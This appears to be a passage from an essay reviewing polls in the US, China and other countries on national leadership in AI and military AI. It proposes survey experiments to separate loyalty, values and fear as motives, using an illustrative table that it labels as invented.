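A survey by the Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council, conducted between September 25 and October 5, 2026, distinguishes safety from primacy. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that Americans of both parties considered avoiding war with China a very important goal. Republicans also wanted the United States to stay stronger than China and were uncomfortable with the idea of China becoming equally powerful. Democrats were divided over accepting China as a global power alongside the United States. Brookings' *How do Americans view China?* (2026) discusses generational as well as partisan divides.

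If equality makes someone uncomfortable even when it wouldn't bring war, defense alone may not explain why they want a lead. They may value primacy for its own sake or think equality would be dangerous in the long run. The survey was about power in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

### Evidence from China and third countries

There is much less evidence from China, and none of the surveys cited here asked Chinese people how important it is for China to lead in AI. The closest is a 2025 survey by the Chicago Council and the Carter Center about China's place in the world. Broomby (2025), in *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance*, reports that 48 percent thought China should share leadership in the international system, while 41 percent thought it should have a dominant role. Sixty-one percent wanted China to balance friendly cooperation with the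 United States and limiting American power, as appropriate. Those who thought China was economically stronger than the United States were more likely to want to limit American power.

If that last finding also applies to AI, Chinese support for cooperation might shrink as Chinese models catch up. The share who privately want dominance could also be higher than 41 percent, because the official line in China is that leadership should be shared, and people in an authoritarian state may hesitate to tell a pollster that they disagree with their government.

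In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. They asked about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether the system could kill and how much it did without a person. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. So at least one limit on military AI is relatively attractive to the public in both China and the United States, although people could still accept such force if a rival used it first.

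Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less willing to let armies use it, but found the opposite. They suggest that some of these people may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. The study can't confirm this, because it measured both attitudes at the same time. Belief that AI is beneficial was the best predictor of support, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. If that is right, everyday experience of AI may shape opinion about weapons more than views about any particular rival do.

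People outside the two leading countries have less reason to want either to win. The consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria. In 11 of those countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. But people trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japan's, with America's just behind. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust.

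The preference for domestic models is widespread, which suggests that few publics would be content with whoever happens to be ahead. It looks like partiality, but people can trust a model without wanting its makers to lead. A Brazilian may trust a Brazilian model because it handles Portuguese well and Brazilian courts can punish its maker, without caring more about Brazilians than about anyone else. And Japan's high ranking can't be the result of people trusting whichever country is most powerful in AI. We can't tell from Public First's question whom Brazilians would choose to lead, or whether they would rather that nobody did.

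### A question that would separate the motives

People may want their country to lead out of loyalty, because they believe its values are better, or because they fear a rival. None of these surveys cleanly separates these motives, so people with any of them could give the same answer to "How important is it for the United States to lead?"

A RAND survey found that people who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age, but were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that many people want an American lead in order to seize the technology's opportunities, while their worries about China come from broader views of that country. This is plausible, but it doesn't show whether they want those opportunities for Americans or for everyone.

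American Compass asked the 909 voters who opposed at least some chip sales to choose the best argument for restricting them. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44 percent chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian regime, 18 percent chose China's record of taking American companies' technology, and 17 percent chose building the biggest possible lead. This suggests that the nature of China's government matters more to these voters than a lead for its own sake. But people could choose the most popular argument because they think authoritarian rule is bad for the Chinese or because they think China threatens Americans.

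A survey experiment could do better by changing one fact at a time. Each person would read one version of this question, chosen at random:

> The United States and another country are both close to building the world's most advanced AI. The other country is [a democracy governed as well as the United States / a one-party state]. Whichever country builds it first [will / will not] be able to force other countries to obey it. Americans will have the same jobs and pay the same prices either way. From 0 to 10, how important is it to you that the United States builds it first?

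Suppose the average answers were these, which are invented:

| | First country can't force others to obey | First country can force others to obey |
|---|---|---|
| **Other country is a well-governed democracy** | 4 | 5 |
| **Other country is a one-party state** | 5 | 9 |

The 4 in the first cell would mostly measure loyalty, because the rival there is governed equally well, threatens nobody and takes no American jobs. Making the rival a one-party state adds 1 point even when it can't dominate anyone, which is the effect of values alone. Fear alone also adds 1 point, when the rival is a democracy with the power to dominate. The other 3 points appear only when a one-party rival could dominate, so they depend on both motives together. Another version could describe a United States that had stopped holding free elections, to find out how many Americans would still want it to win.

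Pollsters should ask Chinese people the same question about China, and ask Brazilians whether they would prefer the United States or China to lead. If Brazilians objected to a one-party state leading in AI about as strongly as Americans did, the American objection would be less likely to come from national loyalty. Chinese respondents might not feel free to criticize their own government, but they could still answer the versions in which only the rival changes. Some people in every country would not believe the premises, particularly that the winner couldn't dominate anyone, so pollsters should ask afterward what respondents had assumed.

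A second experiment could estimate the outsider weight, *w*. Half the sample would say how many expected deaths in their own country they would accept for a better chance of leading in AI, and the other half would say how many they would accept abroad. If the typical answers were 200 at home and 1,000 abroad, people would be counting a foreigner's life as about a fifth of a compatriot's, or a *w* of 0.2. Since each person would see only one version, nobody would have to say that foreigners count for less.
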